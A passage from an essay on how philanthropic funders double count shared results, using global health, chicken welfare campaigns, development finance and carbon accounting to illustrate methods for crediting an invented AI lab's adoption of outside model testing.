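Under the compromise, the donor's $1 million raised SCI's income by $500,000 and freed the other $500,000 for other charities. A report that the donor had given SCI $1 million would be true, but anyone calculating the gift's cost-effectiveness from SCI's results alone would wrongly apply those results to the half that in effect funded other charities.

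GiveWell explains that if someone gives $50 to a vitamin A program that GiveWell was going to fund fully anyway, GiveWell can move $50 of its own money to malaria nets, so the donor has in effect paid for nets. GiveWell therefore publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for the grants it makes and not for individual donations, whose final effect it can't trace.

### When the funder counts the result too

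A grantmaker and its grantee can both claim the same result. If a foundation gives A the $2 million that A spends, both can report the same 120 units. Someone who adds the two reports, including their costs, gets 240 units for $4 million, when the true total is 120 units for $2 million. The ratio is 60 units per million dollars either way, so the error doesn't show up in it.

The ratio itself is distorted if the foundation counts only its own running costs. Suppose its staff spent $0.1 million investigating A. Dividing 120 units by that amount gives 1,200 per $1 million, 20 times A's figure. This figure may help the foundation decide whether to hire another grant investigator, provided it would otherwise have spent the $2 million on something worthless. It doesn't show what another dollar for grants would achieve.

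The Congo grant had several such layers. Coefficient Giving (2026), formerly Open Philanthropy, announced the $276 million grant as its largest, and GiveWell describes it as GiveWell's largest. Coefficient Giving supplied $212 million from the foundation Good Ventures, and GiveWell supplied the other $64 million. Both expect the whole grant to prevent about 67,000 deaths. Both also disclose that they shared the cost, so an attentive reader won't be misled. But someone compiling a list of each funder's largest grants could easily count the grant twice and record $552 million and about 134,000 deaths prevented.

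The distortion is worse if each funder divides only its own contribution by the total number of deaths prevented. The grant as a whole costs about $4,100 per death prevented. Neither funder has done this, but Coefficient Giving could get about $3,200 by counting only its $212 million, and GiveWell could get under $1,000 by counting only its $64 million.

Coefficient Giving and GiveWell differ on what would have happened without the grant. Coefficient Giving says 10 of the country's 26 provinces would have gone unfunded, and GiveWell says roughly 16 would have had no net campaign. The two figures may measure slightly different things, but even partners on one grant can start from different baselines.

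Longer-term totals also overlap. GiveWell estimates that the $1.45 billion or more it directed to its current top charities between 2009 and 2024 will save about 340,000 lives. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says its global health grants have saved over 100,000 lives. Coefficient Giving has funded GiveWell's recommendations for a decade, so the two totals probably include many of the same lives.

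A funder can avoid part of the problem by counting a grantee's full costs. Coefficient Giving supports groups that raise money for effective charities, and often pays about half the budget of the more established ones. When it estimates how much a group raises per dollar spent, it uses the group's full projected budget. If it counted only its own half, a group that raises $5 per dollar would appear to raise $10, and whoever paid the other half could claim the same $10.

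In 2025, ten of these groups moved about $14 million to charities and achieved an average return of about five to one, after Coefficient Giving adjusted for the quality of the charities and for what donors would have given anyway. The charities can still report everything they did with the $14 million.

### What AI safety funders publish

No major AI safety funder appears to have published a calculation that divides the value of a change in a lab's policy by what everyone spent on it. Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge describe grants and sometimes results, but they don't say how they would split the credit with other contributors.

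Coefficient Giving mostly reports how much it gives. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It treats these figures as a proxy for finding more good opportunities and says moving money isn't the goal. Spending is easy to verify, but it only measures cost. A funder that doubles its spending on a crowded campaign may not change the outcome.

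The CEO's letter claims that Coefficient Giving "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security", and gives the example of MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. Coefficient Giving made its first grant to MATS, of $250,000, in 2019, when the program was a side project. MATS now trains about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field.

Coefficient Giving doesn't divide the work of all those alumni by $250,000. The resulting ratio would look impressive, but it would leave out the later costs, the alumni who would have entered the field anyway, and the employers who paid them. In the same letter, Coefficient Giving also says that a staff member who co-invented a malaria vaccine as a graduate student deserves much more credit for the vaccine than its own later funding does.

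Double counting could affect Coefficient Giving's grant decisions even without a published cost-effectiveness ratio. It funds both MATS and Redwood Research, an AI safety lab. If a MATS graduate joined Redwood and helped persuade a frontier lab to adopt outside testing, MATS could report a successful placement and Redwood a policy success. A grantmaker reviewing both organizations might count that person's work twice and renew both grants partly because of it.

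Longview Philanthropy publishes less detail. Its *Frontier AI Fund* page says that the fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, and offers the first report on those grants to prospective donors of more than $100,000. Longview's annual report for another of its funds describes six grants made in 2025, including work on AI policy in the United States and Europe. Founders Pledge likewise describes what its five grants of early 2026 were meant to do for regulators and related institutions.

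There are good reasons not to publish a ratio. GiveWell (2026) calls its own estimates "extremely rough", even though it can use mortality surveys and randomized trials. Nobody can count the catastrophes that a lab's policy prevented. Global health funders can also check each other's figures. When Coefficient Giving did this for a set of GiveWell grants in 2025, its estimates were on average only 1.11 times as high as GiveWell's. AI safety funders have no common unit for such a comparison, and a precise-looking number could easily mislead more people than it helped.

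But outside donors can then check very little. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by Coefficient Giving staff, lists access to private information about grantees and their impact as an advantage of working there. By policy, Coefficient Giving does not publish assessments of the individual fundraising and careers groups it funds, though it will discuss them with interested donors. A donor deciding between A and Project R could ask in such a conversation whether the 120 units in A's file also appear in B's.

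## Ways to count a shared result once

If nonprofit A's file and campaign group B's file both contain the same 120 units, a funder needs a way to count them only once. There is no settled method for changes at AI labs. People who fund animal welfare, lend to developing countries or report carbon emissions have faced the same problem for longer, and the drawbacks of each of their solutions are fairly easy to see.

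### Evaluating the whole group

The simplest solution is to compare the total result with what all the organizations spent, rather than assess each organization separately. The most thorough example is Saulius Šimčikas's *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* (2019), which estimated what charities' campaigns for chickens had together achieved by the end of 2018. Since 2005, charities in many countries have pressed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and more recently to improve the lives of broilers (chickens raised for meat).

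The calculation starts with the number of chickens that companies' pledges cover in a year. Šimčikas left out 79 to 180 million hens that would probably have been cage-free anyway, reduced the rest to allow for broken pledges, and estimated how many years a pledge would make a difference. Dividing the result by the campaigns' cost of $54 million to $120 million gave 9 to 120 years of chicken life affected per dollar.

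Several groups often campaigned for the same pledge. In 2018, for example, the hotel company Marriott promised to go cage-free worldwide after a campaign by 59 organizations. Šimčikas thought it would be very complicated to work out how much each charity had influenced such a pledge. A group estimate avoids this problem by counting the hens affected by Marriott's pledge once and comparing that number with the movement's combined spending.

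Counting a shared result once still requires checking for overlaps. Some worldwide pledges included American hens that were already in the American total, so Šimčikas lowered the worldwide figure. Two pledges can also cover the same broiler chicken if one restaurant chain buys its wings and another buys its breasts. Costs can overlap too. Open Philanthropy had granted about $30.6 million for relevant work that already appeared in the charities' own spending, so Šimčikas added only the grants missing from those figures.

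Šimčikas also gave a reason for not dividing the credit. Suppose one charity persuades companies to promise to use healthier breeds of chicken and another develops the breeds. If each gets half the credit and the first is cheaper, the first will look like the better investment, but the pledges it wins may be useless if the second charity fails. A funder who ranked B first in version 1 of the running example because it had the highest share per dollar would make this mistake.

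#### What would have happened without the group

A group estimate still depends on a guess about what would have happened without the campaigns. Šimčikas thought pledges would make a difference for 4 to 36 years, with a mean of 15. A reader calculated that this guess accounted for about three quarters of the uncertainty in the result. Using another analyst's assumption of a flat five years gave 7.5 to 24 years of chicken life per dollar. Šimčikas replied that nobody seemed to know the right value.

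The estimated impact also depends on which organizations are assumed to be absent. A Founders Pledge report estimated that one charity, The Humane League, brought cage-free and broiler policies forward by one year on average. Šimčikas objected that this assumed every other organization would have carried on as before, and considered the estimate too low even under that assumption. But a low figure for one charity is compatible with a high figure for the whole movement, just as A can have an impact of zero in version 2 when the group's impact is 120.

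An evaluator therefore has to match the costs to the comparison. In *Cost-effectiveness of Anima International Poland*, a later study commissioned by the charity, Šimčikas compared the charity's past cage-free work with a Poland that had never had any professional cage-free campaigning. He estimated 193 animals helped per dollar against that baseline and 107 against a different one. The first baseline also removes the work of any other professional groups that helped win the same pledges, so their spending belongs in the calculation too.

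#### Where the group ends

Šimčikas counted undercover investigations as a cost of the campaigns but left out the $25.7 million that supporters spent on three American ballot initiatives, although the laws and the pledges probably helped each other. Earlier vegan campaigns may also have helped by drawing people into the movement. Šimčikas excluded them, along with the schools that activists attended, because including them would make the estimate less useful to someone deciding whether to fund more campaigns.

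These choices can change an estimate substantially. Under Šimčikas's most pessimistic assumptions, the campaigns affected 3.7 hen-years per dollar. Including the cost of American ballot initiatives and lobbying, and the budget of one charity evaluator, reduced this to 2.7. Adding another $200 million for making companies keep their promises, without assuming that more of them would comply, reduced it to 1.25.

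Enforcement is likely to be a significant cost at AI labs too. Compassion in World Farming, a charity that campaigns on farm animals, assumes that winning a pledge and following it up each take half the total effort. If the same were true of outside testing at the lab, the full cost would be $8 million and the return would fall from 30 units per $1 million to 15.

#### What the average hides

The main drawback of a group average is that funders can't use it to decide whom to support. Outside testing returned 30 units per $1 million in both versions of the example, but in version 2 the lab would have adopted the testing without A's $2 million. Šimčikas likewise suspected that some expensive campaign work had achieved little or nothing, and warned that the estimate didn't measure what another dollar would achieve.

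Later estimates have gone both up and down. In a discussion under *Prioritising animal welfare over global health*, Šimčikas described a more detailed, unpublished estimate of 65 years of chicken life per dollar for reforms in 2019 and 2020, and about 2.5 times as much for 2016 to 2018. It covered laws as well as corporate pledges, unlike the 2019 estimate, which Šimčikas now thought had been too low. Open Philanthropy, however, judged that the next dollar for farm animals would do about a fifth as much good as the 2019 average. *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare* applies that fraction to cage-free campaigns and gets 10.8 chicken-years per dollar instead of 54. These figures are compatible, because a movement can have an excellent record and few equally good opportunities left.

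A grantmaker could use the group method on its own grants. A commenter under Savoie's post suggested that funds that support many interacting organizations should perhaps estimate the return on the whole portfolio, and another agreed that adding up the impact of each grant would be a mistake. This would at least keep a funder that supports both A and B from counting the 120 units twice in its own total.

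#### One charity's discount

Donors still want to know what one organization does with their money. *It Only Takes 50 Cents* (Mills and Sweeney, 2025) explains to The Humane League's supporters how the charity estimated its own results for 2015 to 2024. The charity counted the hens covered by pledges it had worked on, multiplied by the share of each pledge that companies had fulfilled, took 50% of the credit, and divided by its own costs. The result was about two hens spared from cages per dollar, or about four if the charity had taken full credit.

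Claiming half the credit is a reasonable attempt at modesty, but the charity chose that figure on its own. It founded the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition that had 96 members by mid-2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *A case study on corporate campaigns for farm animal welfare*. If each of the 59 organizations behind the Marriott pledge claimed half the credit, their claims would add up to more than 29 times the number of hens the pledge covers.

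The 50% also has no clear connection to what the charity changed. The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* says hens have almost no chance of leaving their cages if the charity and other activists do nothing. That scenario removes the whole movement, not just the charity. The charity then applies a flat multiplier to estimate its own share, because it played a larger part in some victories and a smaller part in others.

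### Dividing by an agreed convention

Fixed percentages prevent double counting only if the percentages for everyone who might claim the result add up to 100. Development lenders have such a system. Governments and public banks that invest in poorer countries hope to attract private money as well, and several often invest in the same project. The OECD's *Handbook on measuring and reporting on Mobilised Private Finance* (2025) sets out how they should divide the credit for the private money.

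The rules vary with the type of investment. For a loan from several lenders, half the credit goes to the public institution that arranged it. The other half goes to all the public lenders, including the arranger, in proportion to what each lent. If *P* is the private money, then:

Arranger's credit = *P*/2 + (*P*/2 × arranger's loan / all public loans)

Another public lender's credit = *P*/2 × its loan / all public loans

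In the handbook's example, private lenders put in $7 million, the public arranger lends $10 million and a second public institution lends $5 million. The arranger gets credit for $3.5 million because it arranged the loan, plus two thirds of the other $3.5 million, or about $5.83 million in all. The second institution gets credit for about $1.17 million. Together they report exactly $7 million.

For investment funds, the OECD divides half the credit equally among the public investors who bear the most risk, because it assumes that they do the most to attract private money. It divides the rest in proportion to the size of each investment. Dividing all the credit by size would be easier, but according to the handbook, it would give too little to small institutions that invest relatively little but do much of the work on a deal, such as checking the project. Campaign group B, which had the smallest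 budget of the three parties at the lab, could object to a division by budget for the same reason.

The OECD also checks the reports. Each institution states how much it invested, how much all public institutions invested, and the total private investment before credit is divided. Staff can use these figures to see when two institutions are reporting the same private loan.

#### Two conventions at once

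The multilateral development banks use another rule, which credits all the private money in a deal to the institution that led it. They identify the leader by the fees it received. According to the OECD, the banks designed this method to tell their shareholders how much private money each bank had attracted, while the OECD wanted international totals without double counting.

Either rule works if everyone follows it. But if the arranger in the example reported $7 million under the banks' rule and the other lender reported $1.17 million under the OECD's, the total would be $8.17 million. The banks and the OECD compared their methods in 2019 and could agree only on how to explain the difference. They are still discussing how to bring the methods closer. AI safety funders would probably find it harder to agree, since they don't share a unit of value.

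#### Financed emissions

Banks and investors use a simpler convention to report the greenhouse gases that their money helps produce. The best-known standard comes from the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, an industry group. For a loan to a private company, the calculation is:

Financed emissions = company's emissions × outstanding loan / (company's total equity + debt)

Suppose a company has $500 million of equity and debt and emits 100,000 tonnes a year. A bank that has lent it $50 million provides a tenth of the financing and so reports 10,000 tonnes. If every lender and shareholder does the same calculation, their figures add up to 100,000 tonnes.

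The bank's figure doesn't measure what its loan changed. If the bank sells the loan to another bank, it reports 10,000 tonnes less, but the company emits as much as before. For a company listed on the stock market, the standard uses the market value of the shares, so a rise in the share price can lower a lender's figure and raise the shareholders' figures without any change in emissions. Some double counting also remains. A bank that lends to both a power station and a factory that buys its electricity can count the same emissions under both loans.

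#### Applying the conventions to the lab

We could divide the 120 units from outside testing in proportion to spending, as in the financed-emissions standard. Or we could use the OECD's rule for loans and treat the insiders as the arranger, because they got the procedure adopted within the company.

| | Cost | Credit divided by spending | Half to the insiders, half by spending |
|---|---|---|---|
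| Insiders | $1.5 million | 45 | 82.5 |
| A | $2 million | 60 | 30 |
| B | $0.5 million | 15 | 7.5 |
| Total | $4 million | 120 | 120 |

Both columns add up correctly, and both would be the same in version 2, where the lab could have done without either A or B. The OECD acknowledges this limit. Its method requires that private investors would not have invested without the public institutions, and for most types of investment the handbook assumes this before the formula divides the credit.

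Dividing credit in proportion to spending also gives every party the same credit per dollar, 30 units per $1 million, so it can't help anyone compare organizations on that measure. The rule rewards waste as well. If A had spent another $1 million on a conference that changed nothing, its credit would have risen from 60 units to 72, and the insiders and B would have lost 12 between them.

The rule does work well when the contributors supplied the same thing. Coefficient Giving and GiveWell, for example, expect their joint grant for malaria nets to prevent 67,000 deaths. Dividing that number in proportion to what each paid would give Coefficient Giving about 51,500 and GiveWell about 15,500. Each could publish its figure without inflating the total, and nobody has much reason to object, since both funders' dollars bought the same nets. But the parties at the lab supplied tests, pressure and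 access to executives, and a dollar spent on one can't replace a dollar spent on another.

### Selling a result once

Paul Christiano's impact certificates assign credit by ownership instead of by the formula. If B sold its certificate for outside testing to a foundation, B would have to stop counting the result in its later totals, and the foundation could count it instead. The price would show how much a buyer was willing to pay for the result, which most annual reports can't show.

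Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace tried the idea on a small scale in 2015, when they bought certificates for completed projects. Since 2022, the developers of Hypercerts have built a digital version, in which each certificate records who did what work and when.

A certificate prevents double counting only if there is just one for each result, so it matters who may issue it. Supporters of the scheme usually give that right to whoever did the work, which is clear enough when one person writes a textbook. For outside testing, though, the insiders, A and B all did some of the work, and the lab could argue that it owns what its employees did on company time. A's funders may feel that they already bought the result when they paid A's salaries. If A sells the certificate anyway, the buyer and the original funder will both report the result.

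One answer is a joint certificate that all the contributors have to sign. Suppose a buyer offers $6 million for the whole change and the parties split the money by their Shapley values. In version 1 each gets $2 million, so A only recovers its costs, while B makes $1.5 million. In version 2 the insiders get $4 million and A and B get $1 million each, so A loses $1 million. A and B would therefore want the others to believe version 1, and the insiders would want them to believe version 2. Any party could also refuse to sign until it got a better share. The certificate gives the parties a strong reason to agree on how to divide the credit, but it doesn't provide a way to work out what the division should be.

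The other way is to let each party issue a certificate for its own work, and to check that no two certificates describe the same work. Hypercerts takes roughly this approach. A could sell a certificate for developing the tests, and B could sell one for the campaign. But both kinds of work led to the same 120 units, so the buyers of the two certificates could each report the whole result, even though they would own different work.

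An employee who persuaded executives in a confidential meeting can hardly claim that on a public certificate. If employees can't sell certificates, the money goes to the outside groups, which contributed least in version 2.

### Describing a contribution without a percentage

An evaluator can also decline to put a number on anyone's share. John Mayne, who had worked in Canada's Office of the Auditor General, developed a method for this called contribution analysis and set it out in *Addressing Attribution through Contribution Analysis* (2001). Evaluators of government programs and foreign aid have since used it widely.

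The evaluator first writes down how the work was supposed to lead to the result, step by step, and what else might explain the result. The evaluator then collects evidence on each step and each rival explanation, and drafts an account of what the organization contributed. After gathering more evidence on the weakest points in that account, the evaluator revises it. If the organization did what it planned, the expected steps followed, and the other explanations don't fully explain the result, the evaluator can reasonably conclude that the organization contributed.

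For A, the steps might be that it published its tests, the insiders tried them, the executives saw the results, and the lab wrote the tests into its procedure. Emails and dated drafts could support each step. The main rival explanation is B's campaign. A careful evaluator might conclude that the lab uses A's tests, that the executives discussed A's results before deciding, and that B's campaign could also have persuaded them. A funder learns more from this than from "40%", and if B's evaluator reaches a similar conclusion, there are no percentages to add up.

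The method handles redundancy poorly. In version 2, an honest evaluator could find equally good evidence that A and B each contributed, even though the lab needed only one of them. The evaluator would have to ask separately what the lab would have done without each. A written account is also hard to compare with Project R's 100 units, and a funder who has to choose will probably turn it into a number, perhaps without explaining how.

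#### Judging advocates over many episodes

In *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (2011), the political scientist Steven Teles and the writer Mark Schmitt doubted that funders could learn much from any single campaign. Tactics that work one year may fail the next, opponents adapt, and the decisive work may have happened long before the vote. Teles and Schmitt advised funders to evaluate the advocates instead of each piece of advocacy, and to look for organizations that notice when conditions change, have the trust of influential people, and show their influence over a long period. They recommended supporting several such organizations, expecting some to fail, and judging the portfolio as a whole.

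This advice helps a funder account for luck. If B makes ten demands of labs a year, each with a 20% chance of being met anyway, a funder can learn almost nothing from one success. Over three years, B could expect about six of its 30 demands to be met anyway. If labs met 12, the probability of 12 or more being met by luck alone would be about 1%.

The funder would still have to rule out that B chose demands that labs were about to meet. There are few frontier labs, and they copy each other, so 12 changes may come from only three or four independent decisions. A long record also can't show who deserves credit for any one change. If A and B always campaign together, it may not even show which is good at it. Teles and Schmitt accepted that the evaluator would have to rely on experience and on conversations with many people in the field. That is a reasonable way to choose grantees, but other donors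 can't easily check the evaluator's judgment.

### Shared methods and outside evaluation

Savoie didn't expect any one reform to stop double counting but proposed three that might reduce it. The first was for organizations to publish their data and explain how they calculate their impact. The second was for them to agree on common methods and for donors to insist on seeing the data before giving. The third was for independent evaluators to check the results. Savoie thought independent evaluation was the real solution and the hardest reform to carry out. The World Health Organization's inflated death figures had led to the Global Burden of Disease Study, a new project outside the organization that assigns each death once.

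The chicken campaigns have tried some of this. The Humane League published its formula but kept the underlying data private, because reviewers kept drawing conclusions about single years even though a campaign's costs and results usually fall in different years. It said releasing the data seemed less necessary because it had intentionally made its estimate more conservative than others. Without the data, outsiders can't see which pledges it counted, so they can't check whether another group counted them too.

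Evaluators are also some way from sharing common methods. Animal Charity Evaluators' *The Humane League* (2025) estimates that the charity's work to make companies keep their cage-free promises helps 11 hens per dollar. The charity's own figure for all its cage-free campaigns is two. The charity counts a hen once, when it leaves the cage, and assumes it would otherwise have stayed there. Animal Charity Evaluators guessed very roughly how much sooner companies would act because of the charity, and gave the result only moderate weight. Šimčikas counted years of life. All three estimates cover some of the same hens, and a donor can't safely put them in one table.

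Even a consistent method wouldn't be enough, because the insiders, A and B could all use it correctly in version 1 and still report 360 units between them.

Savoie's third proposal is stronger, provided that the outside evaluator starts from the policy changes rather than the organizations. Charity evaluators normally review one organization at a time. Animal Charity Evaluators spot-checked some of The Humane League's most important claims, which should catch a false one, but true claims to the same pledge from different organizations would all pass. The Global Burden of Disease Study avoids double counting because it starts from the deaths and assigns each to a cause. An evaluator of AI policy could start from a list of changes at labs and ask who contributed to each.

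The comparison with deaths is limited because an evaluator can list the changes at labs fairly reliably but can't observe what each was worth. Savoie expected the results of any outside evaluation to depend heavily on the evaluator's values. The evaluator would also need months or years to cover a large field, and more openness than charities usually allow.

Independent evaluation also has limits. Anima International paid Šimčikas for the Polish study. Šimčikas reported no pressure to reach a favorable result, but Anima's own staff guessed many of the inputs because hardly anyone else knew enough to do so. An outside evaluator of a frontier lab would similarly depend on insiders and the groups that had lobbied them.

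### A record for one change

Even without agreement across the field, a funder can keep one record for each change at a lab and have every grant file refer to it, instead of writing the result into each grantee's file. The 120 units are then recorded only once, however many grantees contributed to them.

Here is such a record for the running example. The dates and the sources of the claims and money are invented, like the rest of the case. The last two columns give the date when the lab would have adopted outside testing without the party listed.

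On 1 January 2027, the lab adopts a policy of letting independent experts test each major model and waiting for their findings before release. The policy is expected to last until 31 December 2029, and its value is 40 units a year, or 120 in all. The total cost is $4 million, not counting the lab's cost of running the tests.

| Party | Type of claim, and where the party made it | Cost | Who paid | Date without it, version 1 | Date without it, version 2 |
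|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | "We pressed for it"; private conversation | $1.5 million | The lab | Not before 2030 | Not before 2030 |
| A | "We had the idea" and "we advised on the text"; annual report | $2 million | A foundation | Not before 2030 | 1 January 2027 |
| B | "We pressed for it"; newsletter | $0.5 million | Small donors | Not before 2030 | 1 January 2027 |

The claims column should include only what a party has said. If B had campaigned and then kept quiet, the funder would write "took part, no claim". For private claims like the insiders', the funder should note who else could confirm them.

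The expected dates are the most useful part of the record and the easiest to get wrong. A funder could ask each party about the others as well as itself. If A says the lab would have acted without B, and B says it would have acted without A, the case is probably closer to version 2, though they may just be disparaging each other. If each says the other was indispensable, version 1 is more likely. Asking before the lab decides is better still, because nobody yet knows which answer will be flattering.

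For a real change, the funder could rarely enter a single date in each of the two columns, so it could list a range of dates with a probability for each and name whoever supplied them. It should also note whether another foundation would have paid A.

The value should be recorded only at the top, next to the change, and not in the rows. To measure what its whole program achieved, a funder adds up the values at the top of its records. To assess a new grant to A, it looks at the expected dates and at which other parties have already committed, then works out what A would add this time. These two calculations can give very different results, which is how three parties could each look better than Project R even though their combined effort returned less.

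The record also makes corrections easier. If the lab dropped outside testing at the end of 2027, the funder would change 120 units to 40 in one place. With separate files for A, B and the insiders, the funder would have to correct the figure three times and would probably miss one.
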